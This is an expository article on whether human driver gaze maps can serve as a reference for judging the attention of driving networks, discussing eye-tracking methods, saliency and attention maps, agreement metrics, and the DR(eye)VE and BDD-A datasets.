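# Human driver gaze as a reference for judging driving network attention

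## What driver gaze and network attention maps record

Driver gaze is the direction in which a person's eyes point while driving or watching film of a drive. Since the mid-2010s, computer vision researchers have published several collections of eye-tracking recordings, each with hours of matching road video. They use the recordings to judge driving networks, which are neural networks that take in camera images and output steering, speed or a planned path. If a map of a network's attention resembles a map of where people looked, that seems a good sign. Researchers also use the recordings to train networks to attend where people do. Both uses are based on the idea that a competent driver looks at whatever matters for driving, so a network that attends to the same places is probably using the right evidence to drive.

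How well human gaze can serve as a reference for judging a network's attention depends on what the maps record. A human gaze map comes from the position of a person's eyes, while a network attention map may come from any of three quite different calculations, one of which involves no driving.

### From eye movements to a gaze map

A common research tracker looks like a pair of spectacles. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2023) describes its parts. Infrared lamps light the eyes, a small camera near each eye films the pupil and the lamps' reflections, and a scene camera films the view ahead. To calibrate the tracker, the wearer looks at known targets, which lets the software convert eye position into a point in the scene video. Remote trackers use dashboard cameras instead. They bother the driver less, but most report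 only a zone, such as the windscreen or the left mirror.

An eye tracker's raw output is a list of times and gaze coordinates. The eyes mostly alternate between fixations, when they hold still, and saccades, when they jump. Most fixations last 100 to 600 milliseconds, and most saccades last 20 to 80. Software identifies a fixation as a run of samples that stays within a small angle for a minimum time, but researchers have not agreed on either threshold. In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a review of a decade of studies, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) found minimum durations from 50 to 333 milliseconds and maximum spreads from 0.5° to 5°, so one recording can yield different fixations in different laboratories. Driving adds a further complication because an eye following a passing car moves while staying on one object.

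Trackers also have a small error, typically 0.25° to 0.5° for head-mounted trackers and up to 1° for remote ones in good conditions, according to the same review. The error grows in poor light and at gaze angles beyond 15°. At 50 metres, an error of 1° is nearly 90 centimetres, enough to shift a recorded fixation from a pedestrian to the parked car behind.

To make a gaze map, researchers replace each recorded point with a blurred spot and combine the spots into a heat map over the video frame. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) follows the usual practice for photographs, where each spot is a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) with a standard deviation of one degree. This width roughly allows for both the area of sharp vision and the tracker's error.

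In a laboratory the spots can come from several viewers of the same picture, as they do in Berkeley DeepDrive Attention (BDD-A), a dataset recorded from people watching driving videos. On a real road no second driver can be in the same place at the same moment. DR(eye)VE, recorded from drivers at the wheel, therefore pools one driver's gaze over time. Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, define its map for frame t as

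F(x, y) = maxᵢ N((x, y) | Tᵢpᵢ, Σ)

Here pᵢ is the gaze point in frame i, and i runs over the 25 frames, or one second, centred on t. Tᵢ carries the point from frame i to frame t to correct for the car's movement. N is a Gaussian whose spread Σ they set from the tracker's measured error. They then scale the whole map to sum to 1. Because they take the maximum at each pixel rather than adding the spots, a quick glance at a traffic light makes as high a peak as a long look at the road, and the map records almost nothing about how long or in what order the driver looked at things within that second. Some of the points are not fixations. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) found that blinks and saccades, during which the brain suppresses vision, make up 27% of the DR(eye)VE gaze data.

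### Foveal vision, peripheral vision and covert attention

Eye position is only a partial stand-in for attention because of how the eye is built. The fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision across about 2° of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, note that the fovea takes up 1% or less of the retina's surface but accounts for half of the visual cortex. Peripheral vision starts outside roughly the central 5° and covers more than 95% of the visual field, which spans over 200° from side to side.

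Peripheral vision resolves less detail and is subject to crowding, which makes objects that are close together hard to identify. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give the example of a group of pedestrians waiting at the kerb. A driver looking straight ahead cannot make out the individuals but can detect the group and tell which way it faces, and that is enough for many purposes.

People can also attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. Attention moves to the target of a saccade before the eye does, but it can also shift without any eye movement following. To study covert attention, experimenters ask people to keep their eyes on a central mark while things happen elsewhere on the screen. *Context-dependent modulation of spatial attention* used this method with licensed drivers in a simulated driving task. An eye tracker would record such a participant's gaze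 on the mark throughout.

### Three kinds of network map

A gaze predictor is a network that learns to output the gaze map a human driver would produce. Palazzi and colleagues built one that takes in 16 video frames, about 0.65 seconds, and outputs a map for the last frame. Training reduces the difference between that map and the recorded one. The network does not steer, so close agreement with human gaze shows only that it predicts gaze well. Some newer systems join a gaze predictor to a driving network, but gaze prediction and driving still have to be measured separately. *FocusDrive* (2026), which feeds predicted gaze into a driving planner, reports the accuracy of the gaze maps on one benchmark and the quality of the planned paths on another, which contains 12,146 recorded driving scenarios.

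Attention weights belong to the computation inside a network. A typical attention layer represents each image region i by a list of numbers vᵢ, computes a score sᵢ for it, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer then passes on the weighted sum Σ aᵢvᵢ. In a driving network these weights affect the steering, and laid over the image they look much like a gaze map, but they are hard to interpret. Earlier layers have usually mixed information from neighbouring regions, sometimes from the whole image, into each vᵢ, so a large weight on one region may not reflect the pixels there. If the numbers in vᵢ are close to zero, even a large weight adds almost nothing to the sum. A modern network also has many such layers, each with several sets of weights, so anyone who presents a single map must choose which weights to show or how to average them.

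Researchers compute a saliency map from a trained network to estimate how much each part of the image affects the output. One family of methods uses gradients, which measure how much an output such as the steering angle would change if a pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, produces coarser maps. It weights each feature map in a late layer by the average gradient of the output with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) presents Grad-CAM maps for a network that predicts a driver's next manoeuvre. The highlighted areas are scattered at first and gather on important objects as the clip goes on, which the paper likens to the way people reach decisions. This is a visual resemblance, and gradients alone cannot show that the network reaches decisions as people do.

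The other family of methods alters the input. If a network steers 4° to the left, but only 1° to the left when a parked van in the image is blurred, the van gets a value of 3. D-RISE, a method of this type, covers the image with many random masks and gives the highest values to the regions whose visibility best preserves the original output. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares D-RISE maps of vision-language models with the gaze of people answering the same questions about pictures. Maps made with 400 masks covered less of the image than maps made with 2,000, so the apparent breadth of a model's attention depends on the number of masks.

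Both gradients and blurring can miss objects that influence the network. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be close to zero for an object that has already pushed the output to its limit. Blurring fails when either of two objects would be enough to produce the same output. If two cars ahead are showing brake lights, blurring either one may change nothing, and both would look unimportant.

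### Agreement scores

Agreement is a number for how closely a network's map matches a human gaze map. Divide the view into cells, write Hᵢ for the human map's value in cell i and Mᵢ for the network's, and scale each map to sum to 1. The score that gaze predictors most often train on is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL):

KL = Σ Hᵢ ln(Hᵢ / Mᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 for identical maps, has no upper limit, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Cells where people looked but the network's map is nearly empty dominate the sum, and researchers add a tiny constant to keep it finite. The correlation coefficient (CC) is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of cell values. It runs from −1 to 1, higher is better, and misses count the same as false alarms.

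Information gain brings in a third map, the mean map B, which is the average of the gaze maps in the training data:

IG = Σ Hᵢ (log₂ Mᵢ − log₂ Bᵢ)

The result is in bits and is above zero only when the network's map does better than a fixed map that ignores the current frame. Intersection over union (IoU) compares regions made up of the cells in each map whose values exceed a threshold. It divides the number of cells in both regions by the number in at least one. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the threshold.

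A small example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the view is a strip of five cells. In nine frames out of ten, the human map has 0.80 on the centre cell and 0.05 on each of the others. In the tenth, a pedestrian stands in the last cell, so that cell has 0.80 and the others have 0.05 each. Suppose also that a predictor outputs the centre-weighted map for every frame.

| Score for the fixed central map | Each of the nine ordinary frames | Pedestrian frame | Average |
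|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | −0.25 | 0.875 |
| KL (nats, lower is better) | 0 | 2.08 | 0.21 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.05 | −1.05 | −0.06 |
| IoU, keeping cells above half the peak | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The KL on the tenth frame is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80), or 0.75 ln 16. For the CC, after the mean of 0.20 is subtracted from every cell, the products of the two maps sum to −0.1125, and dividing by 0.45 gives −0.25. The average CC of 0.875 hides the fact that this predictor misses every pedestrian, but information gain reveals it. The fixed central map scores slightly worse than the mean map, which has 0.725 on the centre and 0.125 on the last cell and so gives some weight to pedestrians. A perfect predictor would gain 0.24 bits.

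Real driver gaze is similarly uneven. It tends to rest near the point where the road meets the horizon. Because of this tendency, known as centre bias, a fixed central map scores well.

Training on KL also encourages a network to output the average of the possible human maps when it is uncertain which will occur. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) shows that this average gives the best expected KL. The expected KL is a constant minus Σ E[Hᵢ] ln Mᵢ, and it is smallest when Mᵢ equals E[Hᵢ]. In the strip, always outputting the mean map gives an average KL of 0.16, against 0.21 for the central map, although the mean map finds no more pedestrians. The best map under CC is a different average, taken after normalising each human map, so KL and CC can rank two networks differently.

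The way a gaze map is made also affects how well a prediction scores against it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos trained one gaze predictor, SCOUT, separately on three datasets. Its KL divergence was 1.07 on DR(eye)VE, 1.04 on BDD-A and 0.31 on Look Both Ways, an on-road dataset whose gaze maps cover a large part of the image. They attribute the low figure mainly to these broad maps, which a prediction can match without being precise. Comparing KL values across datasets is therefore of little use.

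Two people watching the same clip look at partly different things, and some of the difference comes from the people and cannot be predicted from the video. Agreement between people therefore limits how well any predictor that uses only the video can score, so a perfect score is not the right target. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) gave a procedure for estimating this limit for photographs, which pools the fixations of every viewer but one, smooths them, and scores the resulting map against the fixations of the viewer left out.

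Pooling gaze from many viewers is essential. Bylinskii and colleagues used 300 photographs that 39 people had viewed. Scored against the map from all viewers, one person's map reached a CC of 0.53 and a fixed central blob reached 0.38. Under KL, where lower is better, the order reversed, with 6.19 for the single person and 1.24 for the blob, because one person's map is almost empty in many places where others looked. A model can therefore score better than one person and still predict gaze poorly. Estimates of the ceiling, which is set by how well viewers agree with each other, are also still changing. *Raising the Ceiling* (2026), which also used photographs, improved the smoothing step and found agreement about 0.15 to 0.4 bits per fixation higher than earlier estimates. With the older method, the best model had seemed to beat the ceiling on nearly all the datasets. In a road recording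 with one driver per trip, the ceiling can't be measured directly because there is no second viewer to compare.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attention map is often used to explain what a network did. Such an explanation can be judged on its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people, and on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what determined the network's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's inner workings would not need the explanation. They say the same of reference answers that people supply, since these reflect human ideas about what the model should do.

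A gaze map comes from people, so by this argument agreement with it measures plausibility. Gaze is behaviour rather than opinion, and in many cases it was recorded from someone who was successfully driving a car, so it is a better guide to what matters on the road than a rater's hunch. But it is still information about a person, and it does not show what happened inside the network.

An attention map that looks human to people does not necessarily match human gaze. In *From Scene to Object* (2026), 20 people each judged 120 driver attention maps, half recorded from real drivers and half generated by a gaze predictor. They judged 88% of the generated maps to be human, but only 56% of the real ones. They were asked whether each map fitted the thinking of a real driver, so they presumably compared it with their own idea of sensible driving, which the generated maps matched more closely than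 the real ones did.

Testing a map's faithfulness means intervening on the network, for instance by erasing the regions the map marks as important and checking whether the output changes. No single test is generally accepted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validation an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

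### Five assumptions between agreement and good driving

Good agreement between a driving network's attention map and human gaze implies that the network bases its driving on the right things only if five further claims are true. If any of them is false, the conclusion may still be true, but it doesn't follow from the agreement.

1. Gaze marks what the driver used. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, point out that a tracker measures only where the eyes point. Drivers take in much through peripheral vision, and they sometimes look straight at a thing and fail to see it. The link between gaze and use is real but loose. In *Measuring Driver Perception*, a study of gaze towards nearby road users, gaze behaviour separated relevant from irrelevant ones with 73% accuracy, yet it was a poor predictor of which ones drivers could recognise afterwards.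 Forgetting may explain some of that gap.

2. What the driver used is what a driving system should use. A person has one small patch of sharp vision and must move it about, whereas a network can receive every pixel at full resolution, from several cameras at once. Drivers also look at things that do not matter. Ahlström and colleagues describe a driver who means to go straight over a junction and glances right to check for traffic. There is none, and the glance lands on a cyclist who is riding away. The gaze map shows a peak on the cyclist, while the useful information was that the road was empty.

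3. The network's map shows what affects its output. For a gaze predictor the claim has no application, since there is no driving output to affect. For attention weights and saliency maps it is the claim of faithfulness, and it needs testing network by network. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against exempting attention weights on the ground that they are part of the computation; studies of language models had already cast doubt on them as explanations.

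4. The score measures more than a shared bias. A network's map may peak near the horizon because the road is usually there, and so may the driver's gaze, whatever is happening in the frame. On the DR(eye)VE test drives, Palazzi and colleagues found that a fixed mean map reached a CC of 0.51 and their trained gaze predictor 0.56. On the stretches where the driver's gaze left its usual place for a reason connected with driving, the figures were 0.22 and 0.41. Most of the overall score came free with the bias, and the predictor's skill showed mainly on the unusual stretches.

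5. Using the same region means using it in the same way. In a second paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. The selection is a faithful account by construction, because the classifier sees nothing else. Yet for one such system a separate program that received only the positions of the selected words, without the words, guessed the verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The selected words could therefore be carrying the answer in their placement. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the classifier exploited this, only that nothing in the design prevents it. The same gap is possible on the road. A driver and a network may both attend to a crossing where someone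 is waiting; the driver is judging whether the person will step out, while the network may have learnt that painted stripes go with slowing down, and would slow for an empty crossing just the same. A score that compares only the positions of the two maps cannot tell these cases apart.

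## DR(eye)VE: gaze recorded from drivers on the road

DR(eye)VE is a set of eye-tracking recordings of drivers in real traffic, made by a computer vision group at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. Alletto, Palazzi and colleagues (2016) introduced it in a paper of the same name. Earlier recordings of driver gaze were not public, and most came from laboratories or from drivers told to look for pedestrians or signs. The people in DR(eye)VE were simply driving, which makes their gaze a strong candidate for a reference on what a driving network should attend to.

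### The recording

Eight drivers, seven men and one woman aged between 20 and 40, produced 74 five-minute sequences over more than two months. At 25 frames a second, that is 555,000 frames, or a little over six hours. The drivers drove in town centres, in the countryside and on motorways, in sun, cloud and rain, by day and by night. Each contributed about 46 minutes on average, so one person's habits can strongly affect the results.

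The driver wore eye-tracking glasses that recorded pupil position 60 times a second, and the team recalibrated them on three points before every sequence. A roof-mounted camera filmed a wider view at higher resolution than the one in the glasses, and logged the car's position and movement. The release contains the fixations, the finished gaze maps, and the car's location, speed and course, according to AImageLab's data request page, *About the dataset*.

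The gaze maps use the roof camera's view, which is close to what a driving network would receive. The roof camera also captures things the driver glances at without turning their head, which the glasses' camera can miss. To map a gaze point from the glasses' view to the roof camera's, software matches distinctive details in the two images and fits a homography, the transformation that relates two views of the same flat surface. It tries many sets of four matched details and keeps the transformation with the smallest error, so a few false matches have little effect.

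A street is not a flat surface, so some error remains. It is worst for objects that are close to the car and well off the fitted plane. For an object at least three times as far from the camera as from the plane, and within 60° of the plane's perpendicular, Palazzi and colleagues put the error below 200 pixels, about a fifth of the frame's height, though their formula gives 280 pixels for those values. This is a worst case, and the true error shrinks as the two cameras get closer together. The cameras, on the driver's head and the car's roof, are not far apart, and in practice the team found that projected objects always landed in the right place. A gaze point could still land on the wrong object when, for example, a pedestrian is right beside the bonnet.

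### From gaze points to a map

Each map combines one second of the driver's gaze, or 25 frames, and keeps the highest value at each pixel. A second homography transfers the gaze points to the central frame to correct for the car's movement. The width of the Gaussian around each point comes from a test in which 20 people looked at calibration patterns 5 to 15 metres away. The Gaussian has a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. This blur accounts for the tracker's error but not for projection error.

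The one-second window is based on psychological studies of how people scan pictures. Over periods shorter than a second, the order in which people look at things varies greatly from person to person, so the map shows where the driver looked but not in what order. The first release also smoothed the points over time, which obscured brief glances. Palazzi and colleagues removed that step because even a brief glance can provide valuable information, such as that a light is red. Scores against the old and new maps are therefore not strictly comparable.

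Pooling over time is a poor substitute for pooling over people, because every map mixes what the scene demanded with what one driver happened to do. A simulator would let many people meet the same event, but Palazzi and colleagues decided against one because drivers carry a lower mental load there than on a real road. (Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, took the opposite course and recorded gaze in a laboratory, including for some DR(eye)VE clips.)

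### Where the drivers looked

Most of the time the drivers looked towards the vanishing point, where the edges of the road seem to meet. They often did not look at road signs, oncoming cars or pedestrians on the pavement. Palazzi and colleagues attribute this centre bias to peripheral vision. Many things that matter to a driver first appear near the vanishing point, so the driver has already seen them by the time they are close and can keep track of them without looking straight at them.

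If the explanation is right, the maps leave out much of what the drivers used. A driving network that attends to a pedestrian on the pavement could rely on the same evidence as the driver and still get a poor agreement score.

The bias grows with speed. The team averaged the gaze maps within five speed bands, from under 10 km/h to over 70, and fitted a Gaussian to each average to measure its spread. The spread shrank as speed rose. Drivers looked around at many objects when the car was nearly stationary, but their gaze stayed close to the vanishing point above 70 km/h. The type of road also changes between the bands, since most of the slow frames come from town centres and most of the fast ones from motorways, where there is less to look at.

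The group has given two incompatible accounts of this pattern. In an earlier paper, *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver*, Palazzi, Solera and colleagues suggested that the useful visual field grows at high speed, so a driver can take in enough of the scene without moving the eyes. In the later paper, the group says the field shrinks because information arrives faster than the driver can handle it. A driver on a motorway would notice much of what lies to the side under the first account, but very little under the second. The recorded gaze would be the same either way, so it cannot show which account is right.

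Gaze also varied with the weather, staying closest to its usual place in rain. The mean map had a KL of 1.53 in rain, 1.61 under cloud and 1.75 in sunshine. Palazzi and colleagues think that rain makes drivers concentrate on the road. Only two of the ten rainy test sequences come from motorways, compared with four of the twelve sunny ones, so motorway driving does not explain the lower KL in rain.

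The researchers also examined what kinds of object the drivers looked at. They used a segmentation network to assign each pixel in every frame to a category such as road, building or person. They then counted the pixels in each category inside the region where the gaze map exceeded a threshold, and raised the threshold in nine steps to shrink the region towards the gaze points. Drivers were probably looking at a category if its share rose as the region shrank, while a category whose share fell probably just lay near what they were looking at.

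Road and vehicles had the largest shares, and people and bicycles had the smallest. In the earlier paper's plots, the axis for the rarest category ends at 1%, while the axis for road ends at 40%. The share for people rose as the region shrank, which suggests that when drivers looked near a person, they were often looking at that person.

The totals for pedestrians could be low even if drivers looked at them, because a person 40 metres away covers few pixels and many stretches of road have nobody on them. A fairer measure would compare each category's share of the gaze with its share of the image. The segmentation could also be wrong, and the team could check it on these videos only by eye. With totals this low, a network can still miss nearly every pedestrian and lose very little of its average agreement score.

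From the start, Alletto and colleagues considered it an open question whether autonomous cars would gain anything from human-like attention. They noted that people attend selectively because the brain has limited resources, whereas a computer can be given more hardware. They also noted that drivers look at only a small part of the signs, cars and traffic lights around them, partly because they know the route, and that relying on that knowledge can lead to mistakes when the signs change. A machine that copied this habit would be prone to the same mistakes.

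### When gaze leaves its usual place

Most frames are uninformative because the centre bias makes gaze easy to predict. Palazzi and colleagues therefore selected the stretches where the gaze map's correlation with the average map for the same sequence was below 0.3. These came to 108,060 frames, about a fifth of the dataset. Several people then inspected the frames and sorted them into four categories.

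- **Acting**: the driver looks away from the usual place for a reason connected with the task, such as turning, overtaking or changing lanes.
- **Inattentive**: the driver looks at something unrelated to driving, such as an advertisement.
- **Subjective**: the glance depends on the driver's own experience. A newcomer may read a roadside sign that a daily commuter ignores.
- **Error**: the tracker failed, for example in extreme light, or the software matched the two views wrongly.

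The acting label matters most for testing a gaze predictor, but it covers every selected frame that the annotators did not place under another label, so some acting frames may contain glances with no clear purpose. Acting frames are also hard to tell from subjective ones on video, because doing so requires guessing what the driver already knew. Kotseruba (2024) later studied how task and context affect gaze in a dissertation, *Investigating and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*.

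The inattentive frames are a problem for using gaze as a standard. The annotators could not have identified them from gaze alone. They had to judge for themselves what mattered on the road, so in these frames their judgement replaces the driver's gaze as the standard for good attention. A network that ignored the advertisement the driver was reading would get a lower agreement score, although its attention would be better than the driver's. These frames also remain in the full test set, where they lower the score of a predictor that keeps its attention map on the road.

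The screening covers only frames in which gaze has left its usual place, so it would miss a driver who was daydreaming with eyes on the vanishing point. It is unknown how many of the other 447,000 frames show this kind of inattention.

In their earlier paper, Palazzi and colleagues assumed that the drivers were driving thoughtfully and that distractions follow no pattern, so a network trained on enough data would treat them as outliers. On that basis they hoped to get from where drivers did look to "what the driver should be looking at" in new scenes. But some distractions do follow a pattern. Advertisers design billboards to draw the eye, and if many drivers look at them, a network trained on their gaze will learn to attend to them too. The later paper aims only to predict what most drivers would look at. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets,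 also distinguishes where a driver looked, which recorded eye movements show, from where safety required the driver to look, which they don't.

### The gaze predictor

The network that Palazzi and colleagues trained on these maps has three branches with the same design. One receives the colour video, another the optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the image is moving), and the third the segmentation labels. Each branch outputs a gaze map, and the final prediction is the sum of the three maps, scaled so that its values add up to 1.

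Much of the design is meant to stop the network from simply learning the centre bias. During training, each branch receives the full frame and a random crop covering less than a fifth of it. The driver's gaze may fall anywhere within a crop, so always predicting the centre no longer works. To check that this helped, the team trained a second version on central crops only, then shifted the test clips sideways together with their gaze maps. The second version's KL was 28% worse than the random-crop version's with no shift and more than 200% worse with a shift of 800 pixels in either direction, which shows that it had largely learnt where in the frame people look.

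A smaller experiment shows how easily this happens. The team gave several networks images that were blank or filled with random noise, and trained them to output a white square in the centre. All of them could learn to do it, although nothing in the images indicated where the centre was. The networks could locate it from the padding, a border of constant values that many image networks add around their input at each layer. The square became more exact as the input area affecting each output pixel extended farther towards the border. Training on random crops kept the networks from learning to place the square in the centre. A driving network with ordinary padded layers could learn a central attention map in the same way, and the map would agree with human gaze on most frames without reflecting anything on the road.

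The team used half the sequences for training and half for testing. The same eight drivers appear in both halves, so the results show how well the network predicts these drivers' gaze on new drives, but are weak evidence of how well it would predict other drivers' gaze. The table gives the scores for the full test set and for the acting frames. The recurrent network is an existing video model that the team retrained on DR(eye)VE, and the single-branch predictor comes from their earlier paper.

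| Map | CC, all | KL, all | Information gain, all | CC, acting | KL, acting | Information gain, acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Gaussian | 0.40 | 2.16 | −0.49 | 0.26 | 2.41 | 0.03 |
| Mean map | 0.51 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 2.35 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent network | 0.41 | 1.77 | −0.06 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| Single-branch predictor | 0.55 | 1.48 | −0.21 | 0.37 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Three-branch predictor | 0.56 | 1.40 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 1.80 | 0.51 |

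On the full test set, the three-branch predictor beats the mean map, which never changes, by only 0.05 in CC and 0.20 in KL. Its information gain over the mean map is 0.04 bits, although a KL improvement of 0.20 nats should equal 0.29 bits. This may be because the small constants that keep the logarithms finite enter the two formulas differently. The predictor's lead on ordinary driving is small, and its size depends on details of the scoring.

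Despite its respectable score, the recurrent network had learnt to output something close to the mean map for nearly every frame. Its outputs had a KL divergence of only 0.11 from the mean map, compared with 1.77 from the actual gaze maps.

The three-branch predictor's much larger lead on the acting frames is the best evidence that it responds to the scene. But the selection rule exaggerates the contrast in CC, because the team chose these frames for their low correlation with an average map, so any mean map was bound to do badly on them. The central Gaussian, which is less exact about where gaze should be, does slightly better than the mean map, with a CC of 0.26, and the predictor still has a clear lead over it. The predictor does worse on acting frames than on the rest by every measure except information gain, so it is least accurate in the situations where a driver's choice of where to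 look matters most.

Colour video accounts for most of the performance. The colour branch alone reached a CC of 0.554 on all frames and 0.403 on acting frames, compared with 0.559 and 0.410 for the full network. Nearly all of the difference came from optical flow rather than segmentation. A simple classifier using the activity in the network's last layer could tell whether the car was turning left, turning right, going straight or standing still, with 90% accuracy on 5,000 clips. The network therefore holds information about what the car is doing, which may help it to predict gaze in a turn, although the classifier's success does not prove that the network uses that information.

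Like the human maps, the predicted maps fall mainly on road and vehicles and very little on people and bicycles. The rank correlation between the human and predicted orderings of categories was 0.51. The predictor has thus learned the drivers' priorities as well as the centre bias.

Researchers still use DR(eye)VE as a benchmark. *FocusDrive* reports that DualGaze-VLM, a recent predictor, has a CC of 0.61 and a KL of 1.23 for normal driving. These figures pool DR(eye)VE with Look Both Ways, whose broad gaze maps are easier to match, so they do not measure how much prediction has improved on DR(eye)VE itself.

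### What viewers made of the maps

Palazzi and colleagues also asked people to judge the predicted maps. They drew 400 clips of 40 seconds from the dataset, balanced across weather, light, drivers and surroundings. Half the clips contained acting stretches. They blurred each clip to imitate human vision. The picture stayed sharp at the attended points, and its resolution halved with every 2.3° of distance from them. The attended points came from one of three maps, picked at random: the real driver's gaze map, the predictor's map or the mean map.

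Fifty people with at least three years of driving experience each watched five clips, which gave 250 judgements. After each clip, they said whether they thought the attention they had seen came from a human driver. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how safe they would feel in a car with that driver.

The viewers identified the source correctly about 55% of the time. With 250 judgements, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the result is compatible with both pure guessing and a modest ability to tell the maps apart. Few people have ever seen a recording of a driver's gaze, so the viewers had to rely mostly on their own idea of how a driver should look around.

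Viewers generally felt safer with the predictor's attention map than with the real driver's. Over all the clips, the three maps got similar safety ratings, with the predictor's slightly ahead. In clips without acting stretches, where the car mostly went straight on, the predictor's map and the mean map scored about the same, both well above the real driver's. In clips with acting stretches, viewers felt much safer with the real driver's map than with the mean map, and safer still with the predictor's.

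The comparison may be flawed because the clips were not equally blurred. Those made from predicted maps kept on average only 38% of the resolution of those made from human maps. Palazzi and colleagues worried that a clearer picture might make viewers feel safer. If so, the blur put the predictor at a disadvantage, yet it still scored higher. But blur could also make viewers feel safer by hiding hazards, such as a cyclist at the roadside.

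The difference in resolution points to a further problem in how the team made the clips. The blurring software needs separate points, so they took the 25 highest pixels of each map. In a human map every gaze point has a peak of equal height, so these pixels tend to lie wherever the driver looked during that second, perhaps in several places. In a smooth predicted map they will usually sit side by side. Viewers therefore compared one fairly steady sharp patch from the predicted map with several from the human map that came and went. Some of the human patches were not places the driver had looked at on purpose, since the DR(eye)VE gaze data include blinks and saccades.

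A preference for steady maps would explain why the mean map, which never moves, did so well when the car was going straight, but not why it did worst in the acting clips. In those clips, viewers seem to have wanted the attention to move to the right thing, and the predictor's map moved there more smoothly than the driver's.

The sample is also limited. All 50 viewers were student volunteers from the team's university, aged 21 to 26, and 39 were men. Older drivers or driving instructors might well have judged the clips differently. If the clips were spread evenly, each combination of map and clip type had only about 40 ratings.

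With these reservations, the study is good evidence about how plausible the maps looked to viewers. The human maps recorded, with some error, where a driver's eyes had pointed, and the predicted maps were a network's estimate of the same thing. Viewers judged the predicted maps safer than the human ones. The higher they rated a clip for safety, the more often they mistook a predicted map for a human one, so they seem to have expected human drivers to be careful. The study did not test whether either kind of map would help anyone drive.

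## Berkeley DeepDrive Attention: gaze recorded from people watching videos

Berkeley DeepDrive Attention (BDD-A) is a set of gaze recordings from people who watched dashboard-camera clips in a laboratory instead of driving. Xia, Zhang and colleagues first described the recordings, and a gaze predictor trained on them, in *Training a network to attend like human drivers* (2017). They later revised the paper and renamed it *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, and some results differ between the two versions.

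The team recorded gaze from people watching videos because in-car recording has several limitations. Critical moments are rare on the road, so hours of recording contain little gaze from moments when a mistake could be fatal. DR(eye)VE averages only about one car per frame, according to *CoCAtt* (2021), which introduced a later gaze dataset. A scene may also contain several things that need attention, such as a changing traffic light and a cyclist pulling out, but a driver can fixate only one at a time, and the recording shows only that one. Xia and colleagues argue that networks trained on such data learn to predict a single focus, usually the centre of the road or the car ahead. Drivers also look at irrelevant things, and with one driver per trip there is no other person's gaze to compare a stray glance with.

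In a laboratory, many people can watch the same clip. If one of four viewers glances at a shop sign, that glance makes up only a quarter of the gaze in the map. If two viewers watch a traffic light while the other two watch a cyclist, the map shows both.

### The clips and the task

The clips come from a large collection of crowd-sourced dashboard video. To get busy streets, the team picked videos in which the car averaged less than 10 miles per hour. They then searched these for braking events and cut each clip from 6.5 seconds before the braking to 3.5 seconds after it. This gave 1,232 clips, or about 3.5 hours. The public release is slightly larger because it includes a validation set. *DiffAttn* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 926 training, 203 validation and 306 test clips.

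The team counted any deceleration above 1 m/s² as braking, but drivers often brake harder than that when stopping normally at a red light. Many of the "critical situations" in the revised title are therefore ordinary stops in slow traffic. The clips are still more eventful than those in DR(eye)VE. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that the car is slowing down in 47% of BDD-A frames, compared with 12% in DR(eye)VE, and holding its speed and lane in 28%, compared with 61%. They also found blur, reflections, obstructions or compression faults in nearly 37% of the clips. Some clips end before the car reaches the junction it is braking for.

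Forty-five people with more than a year's driving experience each watched 200 clips while a desktop eye tracker recorded one eye 1,000 times a second, with an average error below 0.5°. They had to imagine that they were driving instructors in the passenger seat, checking a student's driving, and press a key whenever they would have warned or corrected the student.

At least four people watched each clip. The team pooled their gaze and blurred it with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 25 pixels in space, in a picture 1,024 pixels wide, and four frames in time. Most of the gaze in a BDD-A map therefore comes from about half a second, while a DR(eye)VE map pools a full second. Relative to the width of the picture, the blur around each gaze point is over three times as wide in BDD-A as in DR(eye)VE.

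The instructor task also changes what the gaze means, because a driver looks wherever driving the car requires, while an instructor looks for what the student might get wrong. The participants therefore watched with an idea of good driving in mind, but they were only imagining that they were instructors. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy* (Lappi, Rinkkala and Pekkanen, 2017) describes gaze recorded from a real driving instructor at the wheel, who scanned the whole scene constantly and never stared at anything for long, as Finnish driving schools teach. People who imagine being instructors may not look around in this way, and neither recording shows where a real instructor looks while supervising a student.

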